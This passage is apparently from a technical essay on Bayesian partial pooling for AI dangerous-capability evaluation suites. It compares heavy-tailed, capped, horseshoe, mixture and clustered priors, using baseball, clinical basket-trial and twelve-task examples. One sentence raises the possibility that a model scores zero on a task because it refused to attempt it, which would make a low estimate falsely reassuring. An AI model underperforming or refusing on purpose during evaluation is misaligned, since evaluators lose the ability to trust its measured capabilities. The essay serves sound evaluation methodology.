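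Philip Dawid's *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973) examined what happens to posterior expectations as an observation becomes very large. Anthony O'Hagan's *On Outlier Rejection Phenomena in Bayes Inference* (1979) distinguished distributions that lead to the rejection of outliers from those that don't. If the population distribution has a heavier tail than the error distribution, a sufficiently extreme conflicting observation overrides the group, but if the error distribution has the heavier tail, the observation is treated as a large error and the estimate stays near the group.

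Counts of successes can have this second problem, which the normal approximation hides. On the logit scale, the binomial likelihood for a result such as 6 of 10 falls only exponentially in its tails, while a normal population falls much faster. For *s* successes in *n* attempts and a normal population,

$$\text{posterior mean logit}=\mu+A\,(s-n\bar p)$$

where *p̄* is the posterior mean success rate. Since *p̄* can't be negative, the estimate can never lie more than *A* × *s* above the group mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5, *A* is 0.25, so even ten successes in ten attempts can't raise the logit above −2.64 + 2.5, a success rate of about 47%. The full calculation gives about 30%. Under the t population with the same scale, the posterior mean success rate is above 90%.

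The theory supporting heavy-tailed priors is limited. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review results for models ranging from a single observation to many location parameters. They say that these results "do not begin to address" the complexity of models in routine use. An evaluation model with task features, several AI models and nested groups would be one of these more complex models. Gagnon's *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* studies one extension of the theory, to models that predict results from features.

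Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi argue in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials* (2009) that analysts often know a fair amount about the centre and spread of a prior but very little about its tails, yet the tails determine the outcome when the prior and the data disagree. They note that the usual light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic". In a dangerous-capability suite, evaluators may have good grounds for expecting low success rates on most tasks, but those grounds don't establish how improbable a single high rate is.

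### Limited translation and Roberto Clemente

An analyst can also limit the pull directly. In 1971, Efron and Morris noted that the usual Bayes estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior mean, and they proposed compromises between that estimate and the raw result. In 1972, they extended the idea to groups of estimates. Their limited translation rules cap how far an estimate can move from the raw result, measured in standard errors. They found that such rules lose only a small part of the gain in total accuracy from pooling.

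In Efron and Morris's baseball example, the James–Stein forecast for Clemente was 1.56 standard errors below his early average. They called this movement excessive because his performance in other years had shown him to be an exceptional hitter. Capping the movement at 0.68 standard errors gives a forecast of 35.1%, close to his later average of 34.6%.

The statisticians Luis Pericchi and María-Eglée Pérez returned to the same data with heavy-tailed priors in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2026). They matched the middle halves of a normal, a double-exponential and a Cauchy population, so that only their shapes differed. The forecasts for Clemente were 29.0%, 30.4% and 31.4%, respectively. The table compares some of Pericchi and Pérez's forecasts with Efron and Morris's capped ones, for the four best early hitters and two of the worst.

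| Player | First 45 turns | Normal | Cauchy | Cap of 0.68 | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 40.0% | 29.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% | 34.6% |
| Robinson | 37.8% | 28.6% | 30.1% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Howard | 35.6% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 30.8% | 27.6% |
| Johnstone | 33.3% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Munson | 17.8% | 24.5% | 23.8% | 21.8% | 31.6% |
| Alvis | 15.6% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 19.4% | 20.0% |

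Both methods improve the forecast for Clemente, but neither distinguishes an exceptional hitter from a lucky one. Howard and Johnstone also started well, and for them the normal forecast was the best of the three. Munson started badly and then hit well, so keeping his forecast closer to his early average made it worse.

The Cauchy population reduced the mean squared error over all 18 players by 5%. All of the improvement came from Clemente. The total squared error for the other 17 players rose by about 6%, calculated from the forecasts in Pericchi and Pérez's table. Clemente was deliberately chosen as an extreme case, so the example shows that heavy tails can protect an exceptional member of a group, but it is weak evidence that they improve forecasts in general. The cap of 0.68 raised the total squared error on Efron and Morris's scale from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser cap lowered it to about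 4.5 and still gave Clemente 33.4%.

Whether to accept a larger total error depends on what the estimates are for. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, remarked that pulling the best performer's estimate from 40.0% down to 29.4% might seem less desirable if the performer were a drug instead of a baseball player. He also thought that large-scale analyses shouldn't rely on each case's own data alone. Evaluators looking for a dangerous capability have a similar reason to limit the pull on the best result, because missing the capability could do far more harm than a few extra points of error on the ordinary tasks.

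For the critical task, one standard error on the logit scale is √0.42, or about 0.65. A cap of one standard error therefore lets the estimate fall from 0.41 to −0.24, a success rate of 44%. Efron and Morris's cap of 0.68 standard errors would give 49%. The 44% matches the result for the t population only by coincidence, but a cap is easy to explain, because the pooled estimate stays within a stated distance of the raw one whatever happens on the other tasks.

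Duan and Wang's modern method has the same property. It penalises the absolute distance between each task's estimate and a common centre, instead of the squared distance. If a task's score is within the cap of the centre, its estimate is the centre. Otherwise, its estimate is its score moved toward the centre by exactly the cap. The centre is an average that limits the influence of outliers, so a single high score can't move it far.

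Their theorem also bounds the error for every unusual task, but with twelve tasks and the least demanding setting it allows, its cap is about 18 standard errors. The critical task lies 4.7 standard errors from the group mean, so the method could still pool it completely. Evaluators would need a much smaller cap to protect the task.

### The horseshoe prior

Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Polson and James Scott designed the horseshoe prior for groups in which most true values are close to a common point and a few are far away. They introduced it in *The Horseshoe Estimator for Sparse Signals* (2010). Each task gets its own multiplier λ for the spread, alongside a spread τ that all tasks share:

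$$\theta_i\sim N(\mu,\ \lambda_i^2\tau^2),\qquad \lambda_i\sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0,1)$$

When *V* and τ² are both 1, a task's shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + λ²). Its prior distribution peaks at 0 and 1, so the curve is shaped like a horseshoe. Before seeing the data, the analyst expects each task's estimate to move either almost all the way to the group mean or hardly at all.

The horseshoe prior seems to suit a model that fails on almost every task and succeeds on one. Its density is infinite at the group mean, so it shrinks estimates for ordinary tasks very strongly toward that mean, while its tails are about as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's. With a Cauchy population of scale 0.5, the critical task's estimate would be 52%, and a horseshoe should give a similar figure if τ is also 0.5.

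But the shared spread is usually unknown, and a small estimate of it can cancel much of the benefit. Pericchi and Pérez tried a related prior that also has an infinite peak at the centre and very heavy tails, and they estimated its scale along with everything else. This model had the lowest total error of those they tried, but its forecast for Clemente was 29.1%, almost the same as the James–Stein forecast. Their corresponding normal model with an unknown spread gave 28.2%, so the heavy tails raised his forecast by less than one percentage point.

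### Where heavy tails help little

Heavy tails matter only if the data clearly show that a task is extreme. Suppose the model succeeds at the critical task in 3 of 5 attempts. The observed rate is still 60%, but the estimate under the t population with scale 0.5 drops from 44% to about 25%. With only five attempts, the standard error is so large that the model could plausibly have had a lucky run on an ordinary task.

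The same happens with a moderate success rate. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate is 12% under the normal population and 15% under the t. The exact binomial likelihood lowers both by about two percentage points. The choice of tails barely matters, and both estimates are at most half the observed 30%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the estimates would be 24% and 28%. When a model is just beginning to succeed at a dangerous task, evaluators gain more from extra attempts than from a better prior.

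The degrees of freedom are also hard to learn from a small suite. With the scale fixed at 0.5, the critical task's estimate is 52% with one degree of freedom, 44% with three and 28% with ten. The twelve results aren't enough to choose between these values, because only one result is extreme and a wide normal population could also explain it. A normal population with a standard deviation of 1 fits the results slightly better than the t distribution with three degrees of freedom (its likelihood is about 1.3 times as high), but it lowers the critical task's estimate from 44% to 38%.

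Standard model comparisons don't help much either. Pericchi and Pérez compared their models of the baseball data using leave-one-out cross-validation and a similar measure. Neither measure clearly separated the models, and both slightly favoured the normal population. Yet the 80% prediction intervals from the Cauchy models included Clemente's later average, while those from the normal and double-exponential models did not. A comparison averaged over all players is a weak test of the tails, because few players are there.

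Results of 0 or 10 successes in 10 attempts have infinite observed logits. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure, which turns 10 of 10 into a logit of ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.04. Using the binomial likelihood directly is better, but ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with any very high logit, so only the population distribution limits how high the estimate goes. With a Cauchy population, the posterior mean on the logit scale is infinite. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the posterior mean of the success rate or the posterior median.

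Symmetric heavy tails also reduce how far unusually low scores are pulled toward the group mean. In the earlier example, the model does well on the other eleven tasks but scores 0 of 10 on the critical one, for a group mean of 82.5%. With a scale parameter of 0.5 in logits, a normal population distribution gives the critical task a posterior mean success rate of a little over 50%, while a t distribution with three degrees of freedom gives about 9%. The lower estimate prevents a false alarm if the task is a real bottleneck for the model, but it is falsely reassuring if the model merely refused to attempt the task. Evaluators who worry mainly about missed capabilities could make only the upper tail heavy, but they would then overestimate the success rate at real bottlenecks.

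## What do mixture priors do with an extreme task?

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that a task doesn't belong with the others. In the simplest version, each task's true success rate comes from one of two distributions, one for ordinary tasks and a broader one for tasks that could have almost any success rate. Before the test, analysts choose the probability that a task belongs to the broader distribution. The results then raise or lower that probability for each task. A heavy-tailed prior also pulls extreme results less strongly toward the average, but it doesn't give an explicit probability that a task is unlike the rest.

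### How the results change the odds

Take the twelve-task suite again, with Beta(1, 14) as the common part, the flat distribution Beta(1, 1) as the broad part and a starting weight of 10%:

$$p(\theta)=0.9\times\text{Beta}(1,14)+0.1\times\text{Beta}(1,1)$$

Before the test, the odds that the critical task belongs to the broad part are 1 to 9. The analyst then works out how probable the observed score was under each part. Under the flat distribution, all eleven possible scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely, so 6 of 10 has a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. Under Beta(1, 14), its probability is only 0.12%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers, which is about 75:

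$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid 6\text{ of }10)}{P(\text{common}\mid 6\text{ of }10)}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.0909}{0.00121}\approx 8.3$$

Odds of 8.3 to 1 mean an 89% probability that the critical task belongs to the broad part. The estimate for the task is 7/12 (58%) under the broad part and 7/25 (28%) under the common part. Weighting these estimates by 89% and 11% gives 55%. The same averaging gives a 65% probability that the true rate is above 50%, compared with 1.1% under the common part alone.

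| Score | Probability of the broad part | Estimate, common part alone | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 of 10 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 6 of 10 | 89% | 28% | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | Over 99.9% | 44% | 92% |

The mixture prior hardly changes the estimates for the eleven ordinary tasks, but it reverses most of the drop that pooling caused in the critical task's estimate. If the critical task's true rate is 60%, its estimate would average 54% over many repetitions of the test. This reduces the bias from 32 percentage points under the common part alone to about 6.

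With the mixture, the expected squared error for the critical task falls from 0.106 to 0.034, though an estimate from its ten attempts without pooling would have a lower error, 0.024. If the other eleven tasks have true rates of 2%, their combined error is 0.014 with the mixture, 0.012 with the common part alone and 0.022 without pooling. The mixture therefore keeps about five sixths of the benefit of pooling for these tasks. The total error for the suite is about the same as without pooling, so in this example an analyst who cared only about total error would have no reason to prefer the mixture.

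A mixture also helps when analysts estimate the common part from the other tasks. In the twelve-task suite, estimating the population from the eleven ordinary tasks gave a spread of zero and an estimate of 2% for the critical task. Adding a flat broad part with a weight of 10% raises that estimate to 58%. If the true rate were 1.8%, ten attempts would produce six successes only about 7 times in a billion, so the broad part almost completely determines the new estimate.

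But such a narrow common part also makes the analysis sensitive to small differences. A task with only 2 successes in 10 would have a 44% probability of belonging to the broad part. If the ordinary tasks vary more than the eleven results suggest, a slightly easier task could look like an exception.

### How much depends on the starting weight

Few evaluators could say whether the starting weight should be 10% or 1%, yet the difference can decide the result:

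| Starting weight | Probability of the broad part after 6 of 10 | Estimate | Probability of a true rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 30% | 6% |
| 1% | 43% | 41% | 32% |
| 10% | 89% | 55% | 65% |
| 50% | 99% | 58% | 72% |

The 41% estimate in the second row is the average of two quite different possibilities, a rate around 28% and a rate around 58%. Reporting only the average would suggest that the most plausible rate lies between them. A report is more informative if it gives the probability of each possibility and the estimate under each.

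Analysts can also find the weight at which the conclusion changes. Best, Price and colleagues (2021) do this for drug trials in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, and call it a tipping-point analysis. They combine an informative prior from the other patients with a weak prior centred on no effect, then find how much weight the informative prior would need for the drug to count as effective in the subgroup of interest.

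After the test, the critical task's true rate is more likely than not to be above 50%, as long as the starting weight (the chance given beforehand that the task doesn't belong with the others) was at least about 3%. A reader can more easily judge whether the reasons for doubting that the tasks are similar justify at least 3% than whether 10% is the correct weight.

With fewer attempts, the estimate depends heavily on chance, even with a generous starting weight. At a weight of 10%, the estimate is 42% after 2 successes in 3 attempts and 16% after 1 success in 3, so the outcome of a single attempt changes it by 26 points.

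The shape of the broad part matters too. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024) studied mixture priors for clinical trials that use historical data and found that the weight and the settings of the broad part have to be chosen together. A very wide broad part can be less cautious than a narrower one. Suppose the broad part is a normal distribution on the logit scale, centred at a success rate of 20%, and the starting weight is 10%. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the critical task has an 82% probability of belonging to the broad part and an estimated success rate of 52%. These figures fall to 60% and 47% with a standard deviation of 10, and to 13% and 32% with a standard deviation of 100.

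To be useful, the broad part of a mixture prior must give reasonable probability to the success rates that an unusual task might actually have. A standard deviation of 100 logits is too wide, because the total probability is only 1 and nearly all of it goes to rates indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. The broad part then predicts a score of 6 in 10 hardly any better than the common part does, so that score no longer counts as evidence for the broad part.

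### Drugs tested on several diseases at once

Clinical statisticians have studied this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on patients with different diseases, usually cancers that share a genetic mutation. Each disease group corresponds to a task, each patient to an attempt and each response to a success. Some diseases are so rare that their groups have fewer than ten patients. Many analysts therefore use partial pooling, as Berry, Broglio and colleagues proposed in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (2013).

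Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, objected that ordinary pooling can shrink the estimates for extreme groups too much. Their alternative is the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX. The logit of each group's response rate comes from a shared distribution with probability π and from a distribution of its own otherwise:

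$$\operatorname{logit}(\theta_k)\sim\begin{cases}N(\mu,\sigma^2) & \text{with probability }\pi_k\\[2pt] N(m_k,v_k) & \text{with probability }1-\pi_k\end{cases}$$

The broad part starts with weight 1 − π. The model estimates μ and σ from all the groups but gives more influence to those that seem to belong together. The other quantities have a subscript *k* because analysts can choose them separately for each group. For example, *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) centres a group's own distribution on a plausible guess for that group's response rate.

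Wojciekowski's *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)* works through an example with typical settings and four groups, two with 20 patients and two with 10. Two shared distributions, centred on response rates of 10% and 30%, each have a weight of 25%. The remaining 50% goes to a separate distribution for each group, centred on 20% with a standard deviation of 2.5 logits. This last prior is deliberately weak and counts for about as much as one patient, because one patient's result at a response rate of 20% has a sampling variance of 1/(0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25 on the logit scale, which is 2.5 squared. One simulated scenario has the same pattern as the twelve-task suite, with a response rate of 50% in one group of ten patients and 10% in the other three groups.

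Mixture priors also help analysts borrow information from past trials. A new trial may need fewer patients in its comparison group if analysts can use the comparison groups of earlier trials. They fit a hierarchical model to the earlier trials and use its prediction of the new group's rate as a prior, called a meta-analytic-predictive prior. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, mix this prior with a weak one to make it robust. If the new results contradict the historical ones, the weak part gains weight, so the historical data have less influence.

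Evaluators who base their prior on an older AI model could do the same. The weak part would allow for the chance that the new model is different.

The protection is best when the conflict is obvious. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a course page from the drug company Novartis, describes the robust prior as performing well when there is no conflict or a very strong one, and less well when the conflict is moderate. It recommends a method that Holzhauer proposed in 2020 to handle moderate conflict better. The twelve-task suite has the same weakness, because a score of 3 in 10 is only 2.3 times as probable under the broad part as under the common part. With a starting weight of 10% on the broad part, the estimate rises only from 16% to 20%.

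### What the simulations found

In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five groups, mostly of 13 patients each. A 15% response rate in a group meant the drug didn't work there, and 45% was the target for an effective drug. For each method, they set the standard of evidence so that about 10% of groups would wrongly test positive if the drug worked in none of them. The EXNEX model started with 50% weight on each part.

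When the drug worked in only one group, ordinary pooling gave false positives in 16.9% of the other groups' tests, because the successful group raised their estimates. EXNEX reduced this to 11.8%. When the drug worked in some groups but not others, ordinary pooling's false-positive rate rose to as much as 42.1%. With four effective groups and one ineffective one, the EXNEX rate was 16.1%. This last case corresponds to an AI model that succeeds at most tasks but is still stuck at one bottleneck. The mixture reduces the risk of a false alarm about that bottleneck but doesn't remove it.

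Missed effects were clearest in a scenario with unequal groups, where the drug worked only in the smallest group, of seven patients. Ordinary pooling detected the effect in 63.7% of simulated trials, while the other methods, including separate analysis of each group, detected it in about 69% to 70%. Pooling therefore missed the effect in roughly one more trial in twenty than the other methods did. Even those methods missed it in about 30% of trials, because seven patients are so few. Daniells and colleagues gave the ordinary model a very wide prior for the spread between groups. A tight prior, like those in some of the HiBayES examples, would probably have hidden the effect more often.

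If all the groups are alike, a mixture borrows less than it could. When the drug worked equally well in all five, EXNEX detected the effect in 92.2% of tests, compared with 88.0% for separate analysis. Ordinary pooling had the highest rate. To average over many situations, Daniells and colleagues then drew the true response rates at random, with each group equally likely to have a rate between 0% and 15% or between 35% and 50%:

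| Method | False positives | Real effects detected | All five groups judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary pooling | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

On average, EXNEX's detection rate was 1.5 points lower than ordinary pooling's, and it produced about a third fewer false positives. That seems a good trade-off, but the averages come from trials whose rates were drawn evenly from a low range and a high range. A dangerous-capability suite with one high task and many low ones is more lopsided than most of these trials. The results are also for yes-or-no decisions, which a method can get right while still estimating the rate poorly.

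### Can a few groups show whether pooling is justified?

In 2013, Freidlin and Korn tested hierarchical models for trials with several patient groups and concluded that they didn't work well. They found that the results contained too little information to decide whether borrowing across groups was appropriate at all, though analysts had hoped the results would show how much to borrow. They thought that simply combining the groups could still be useful when there was a strong reason to expect the same effect in each. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites their work for the finding that ordinary pooling can greatly increase false positives when the drug works in only some groups. It also gives the example of a study in which the response to a pair of drugs varied greatly between tumour types with the same genetic change.

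One reply was to calibrate the amount of borrowing before the trial. In Chu and Yuan's method, analysts simulate trials in which the groups are alike and trials in which they differ, then choose a formula that turns a standard test for differences into a value for the spread. In simulations by Daniells and colleagues, this kept false positives near 10% when one group stood out, but it detected the real effect only 81.1% of the time. A single unusual group made the method stop borrowing across all the groups. With random response rates, it detected fewer real effects than analyzing each group separately did.

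Daniells and colleagues proposed a modified EXNEX model that uses pairwise comparisons of the groups' results to set each group's probability of sharing. It also excludes a group from sharing if its observed rate is too far from every other group's. In the strictest version, a group can borrow only if at least one other has exactly the same observed rate. When one group stood out, this version detected the effect in 88% of trials, with a false-positive rate of 10%. When all five groups were effective, its detection rate was 89.8%, a loss of over half of ordinary EXNEX's improvement over separate analysis.

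The critical task is the only one in the twelve-task suite that scored 6 of 10, so the strict version would exclude it from pooling and give it almost the same estimate as separate analysis. But it would do the same for an ordinary task with a lucky score. The method uses the results once to set the weight and again to update it, which makes a chance difference look like stronger evidence than it is.

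These replies change the balance of errors or bring in assumptions from outside the results, but they don't add information that the trial didn't collect. When a suite has one critical task, the direct evidence about whether that task belongs with the others is its own ten attempts. A score of 6 of 10 is enough to tell, because it favours the broad part by 75 to 1, but a score of 3 of 10 is nowhere near enough.

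If a starting weight applies to one task only, letting the model learn it instead of fixing it makes no difference to that task's estimate, which depends only on the average starting weight. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* puts a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on the weight, which in this case gives the same answer as fixing it at 50%. According to Daniells and colleagues, Neuenschwander and colleagues also found little difference between fixed and uncertain weights.

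If all tasks share one unknown weight, the results do help estimate it, but most of the information comes from the ordinary tasks. Suppose the analyst treats every weight from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and keeps Beta(1, 14) as the common part. In the twelve-task suite, the other eleven results lower the average weight from 50% to about 9.5%, and the critical task's estimate is 55%. In the 60-task suite, the weight falls to 2% and the estimate to 46%. In the 300-task suite, they fall to 0.4% and 35%. With a shared weight, adding tasks the model fails can therefore again hide the one at which it succeeds.

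### Priors with several clusters

Tasks may form more than two groups. A hacking suite could have one set of tasks that the model nearly always solves, another it sometimes solves and a third it never solves. With a clustered prior, analysts can infer how many groups there are and which tasks belong together. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations* (2012) uses such a prior for a cancer drug trial whose disease subtypes were not exchangeable beforehand. It puts a prior on the possible ways to divide the subtypes into clusters.

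The estimate for a task in its own cluster depends on its own score and the prior for new clusters. A high score is therefore not pulled toward the scores of other tasks, whether it reflects a real capability or a lucky run. The analysis uses the score to put the task in its own cluster and then accepts that same score nearly at face value, so the separate cluster isn't independent confirmation that the task is different.

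The prior on clusters also contains a starting weight, even if the analyst never sets one explicitly. In the widely used Dirichlet process prior, the probability that the last of *m* tasks starts a new cluster is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+m-1}$$

where α controls how readily clusters form. With α = 1, this is 8% for a suite of 12 tasks and 0.3% for a suite of 300. If α stays fixed, a task in a large suite needs much stronger evidence to get its own cluster.

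Clustering tasks by score can also group the critical task with the wrong tasks. The simplest estimator that Srinath and Venkataramanan propose divides the results at their mean and shrinks each side toward its own centre. In the twelve-task suite, the two tasks with 1 success in 10 are just above the mean of 6.7%, so the method would group them with the critical task and pull its estimate toward roughly 27%, the average of the three. They acknowledge that this estimator doesn't always beat separate estimates. They also describe a hybrid that does so for large groups, but their theoretical bounds may be inaccurate for small ones.

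Evaluators can instead group tasks by content. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to measure how similar the test prompts are in meaning, then puts similar prompts in the same cluster. The number of clusters is uncertain and depends partly on the test results, but for any given number, the similarity of the prompts determines the clusters. In tests on two small language models and four sets of attacks, with 25 runs of each combination, the method reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the clusters.

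Their model gives all prompts in a cluster the same success rate, with a flat prior for each cluster, so it pools completely within clusters and not at all between them. If the critical task were in a cluster of its own, its estimate would be 58%. If all twelve tasks were in one cluster, the estimate would be (8 + 1)/(120 + 2), or 7%, lower than under any of the mixtures above. A task worded like the others but requiring a different skill would therefore be badly hidden. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption of a single rate per cluster, which seems essential for a dangerous-capability suite.

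The method does have an advantage for summarizing the whole suite in a single figure, because it gives every cluster equal weight. If the critical task formed one cluster and the other eleven tasks formed another, the critical task would count for half of the overall average instead of one twelfth. The average would then be about 31%, compared with the raw average of 6.7%.

### A separate weight for the critical task

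Analysts can avoid much of this trouble by giving the critical task its own starting weight. EXNEX already allows this, and *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) says the weights should suit the application. Trial designers often use 50% for every group because they know little about which groups are alike. Evaluators of AI models often know more. They have grounds for a higher weight if no other task tests the skill that the critical task requires, or if the developer has just trained the model intensively on that skill. If the critical task is one of twenty similar exercises, a low weight is reasonable.

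Past evaluations can provide some evidence for choosing the weight. In older suites with many attempts per task, analysts could count how often a task with comparable features had a rate far outside the range of the others. If this happened for 6 of 40 such tasks, a weight of about 15% would be a sensible start. The count should include only tasks that resembled the critical one before testing, because a count of all tasks would mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

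A high weight changes the results little when the model fails every attempt. With a weight of 50%, the critical task's estimate after 0 successes in 10 is 4.6% instead of 4%, and the 95% upper bound on its true rate is 14% instead of 12%. Without pooling, the bound would be 24%, so an analyst who is evenly divided about whether the task belongs with the others still gets most of the reduction that pooling offers. After 3 successes in 10, a weight of 50% gives an estimate of 28%, compared with 20% for a weight of 10%. The other eleven tasks can keep the lower weight and nearly all of their shrinkage.

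A larger weight causes more false alarms when the level of concern is low. If that level is 25%, a weight of 50% triggers an alarm at 3 successes, and a weight of 10% triggers one at 4. An ordinary task drawn from Beta(1, 14) scores at least 3 about 6% of the time and at least 4 about 2% of the time. If the level of concern is 50%, both weights require 6 successes, so the false-alarm rate is the same.

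The starting weight should express only how likely the task is to be different. If an evaluator raises it because missing a capability would be terrible, the resulting probability is hard to interpret, because it mixes a belief about the model with a judgement about harm. The evaluator should account for the seriousness of the harm in the level of concern instead.

The broad part of the critical task's prior also needs its own settings. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) fixes the equivalent part before the trial, using simulations or clinical experts' judgement, and treats it as the prior for a group that shouldn't borrow from the others at all. For the critical task, evaluators could ask experts which success rates they would expect if they had no results from the rest of the suite. As with the weight, evaluators should do this before they see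 the score.

### Reporting a range of answers

When nobody can defend a particular weight, analysts can instead choose a set of plausible priors, calculate the posterior for each and report the range. Statisticians call this imprecise probability.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies imprecise probability, which uses a set of priors instead of a single one, to language models. Its example is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. Each prior gives a posterior for the coin's bias, and the outer limits of these posteriors form an envelope, which shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prior. The paper's model, HIP-LLM, combines this approach with partial pooling. It treats broad fields such as law and coding as independent and pools only the subfields within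 each, such as coding in Python and in C++.

They contrast their method with HiBayES, whose priors they describe as non-informative. That description doesn't fit every use of HiBayES, since its narrow prior for the spread could almost erase a high score on a task with only ten attempts. A set of priors that included wider spreads would immediately show this effect.

For the critical task, the set could contain all starting weights from 1% to 50%. The estimate then ranges from 41% to 58%, and the probability of a true rate above 50% ranges from 32% to 72%. If the evaluators' decision depends on whether that probability is above one half, ten attempts are too few to decide. If they run ten more and the model again succeeds six times, the estimate ranges only from 54% to 59%, and the probability is above 60% for every weight in the set.

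How much the starting weight affects the answer depends on the question. HIP-LLM estimates the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. The equivalent for a dangerous capability is the probability that the model will succeed at least once in several further attempts. For five attempts at the critical task, this probability is 79% with a starting weight of 0.1% and 97% with a weight of 50%. Over the same weights, the probability that the true success rate is above 50% rises from 6% to 72%. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so in that case disagreement about the prior matters less than the wider range suggests.

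Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM for separate tasks that each start in a new session. They warn that it doesn't suit agentic work in which earlier outcomes affect later ones through memory or tools. Evaluators could use the same idea for agents if they reset the agent and its environment before every attempt. HIP-LLM also weights tasks by how often users are expected to request them, which makes sense for everyday reliability. But a rare, dangerous task would barely affect the average, so evaluators would have to report its range separately.

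The analyst has to choose which priors to include. If the set includes every weight from 0% to 100%, the estimate for the critical task ranges from 28% to 58%, which only restates the disagreement between relying fully on the common part and not using it at all. A set that is too narrow gives a false impression of agreement. The analyst therefore has to justify the limits, just as they would a single weight, but it is easier to argue that a weight lies between 1% and 50% than that it is exactly 10%.

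## Could the high score be luck, and which mistake costs more?

Heavy-tailed and mixture priors leave a high score mostly intact even if it comes from a lucky run, so evaluators may report an ability that the model doesn't have. That mistake is easy to make in a large suite, and ordinary pooling makes it less likely.

### The best of many scores

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 5% on each of 60 tasks, and evaluators make ten attempts at each. On any one task, the chance of three or more successes is 1.15%. The chance that at least one of the 60 tasks reaches three is

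$$1-(1-0.0115)^{60}\approx 50\%$$

So about half of such evaluations would include a task with an observed rate of 30% or more, at least six times the true rate. The highest observed rate averages about 26%, so evaluators who pick out the highest score and treat it like any other will overstate the model's ability about fivefold on average.

This applies only if the evaluators search the results for the highest score. If they named the critical task before the test, its chance of reaching three successes by luck is still 1.15%, however many other tasks are in the suite.

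A score of 6 in 10 is much harder to explain by luck. At a true rate of 5%, the model would score that high on a given task about 3 times in a million, and on at least one of 60 tasks in about one in 6,000 evaluations. But the tasks may not all have the same rate. Under Beta(1, 14), the fixed prior from the twelve-task suite, a few tasks have true rates of 20% or 30%, which raises the chance of scoring 6 or more on at least one of 60 tasks to about 9%. The pooled estimate of 28% reflects the possibility that the model has some real ability at the task and scored above its true rate by chance.

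### Why pooling helps with many comparisons

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If each of eight tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 34%. With 60 tests it is 95%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.08% for 60 tests. Three successes in ten would no longer count as evidence that a task's rate is above 5%, and the evaluators would need five. The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect.

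Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling deals with the problem better. The correction leaves each estimate where it is and widens its interval, while pooling moves the estimates toward one another. To compare two tasks, an analyst divides the difference between their estimates by its standard deviation, which gives a z-score. In the normal model with sampling variance *V* and between-task variance *A*, pooling changes this score to

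$$z_{\text{pooled}}=z_{\text{separate}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+V/A}}=z_{\text{separate}}\times\sqrt{1-B}$$

If the tasks differ little, *A* is small and almost no comparison looks convincing. If they differ a lot, the scores hardly change. With a shrinkage factor *B* of 0.6, every z-score falls by 37%.

Gelman and colleagues tested this on a study of coaching for a US college admissions test at eight schools. The best school had an estimated gain of 28 points with a standard error of 15, and pooling lowered the estimate to 11. They also simulated 1,000 similar studies in which the schools' true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points. Separate estimates produced at least one statistically significant difference between schools in 47% of the studies, compared with 5% with pooling. Only 63% of all the significant differences from separate estimates pointed in the right direction, compared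 with 89% with pooling.

The drawback was that pooling found very few differences. Only 0.5% of the pooled comparisons were significant, compared with 7% of the separate ones. When Gelman and colleagues doubled the spread of the true effects, the figures rose to 3% and 12%. Pooling isn't always more cautious than a standard correction, though. When they compared average mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences are large, the pooled model supported more confident claims.

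The argument depends on exchangeability. Gelman and colleagues say that pooling suited their examples because all the effects were "estimates of the same phenomenon". Outcomes from very different fields take more work, and Gelman and colleagues wouldn't treat 120 combinations of treatment, outcome, sex and race as exchangeable. They also point out that the traditional corrections make a similar assumption by treating all comparisons alike.

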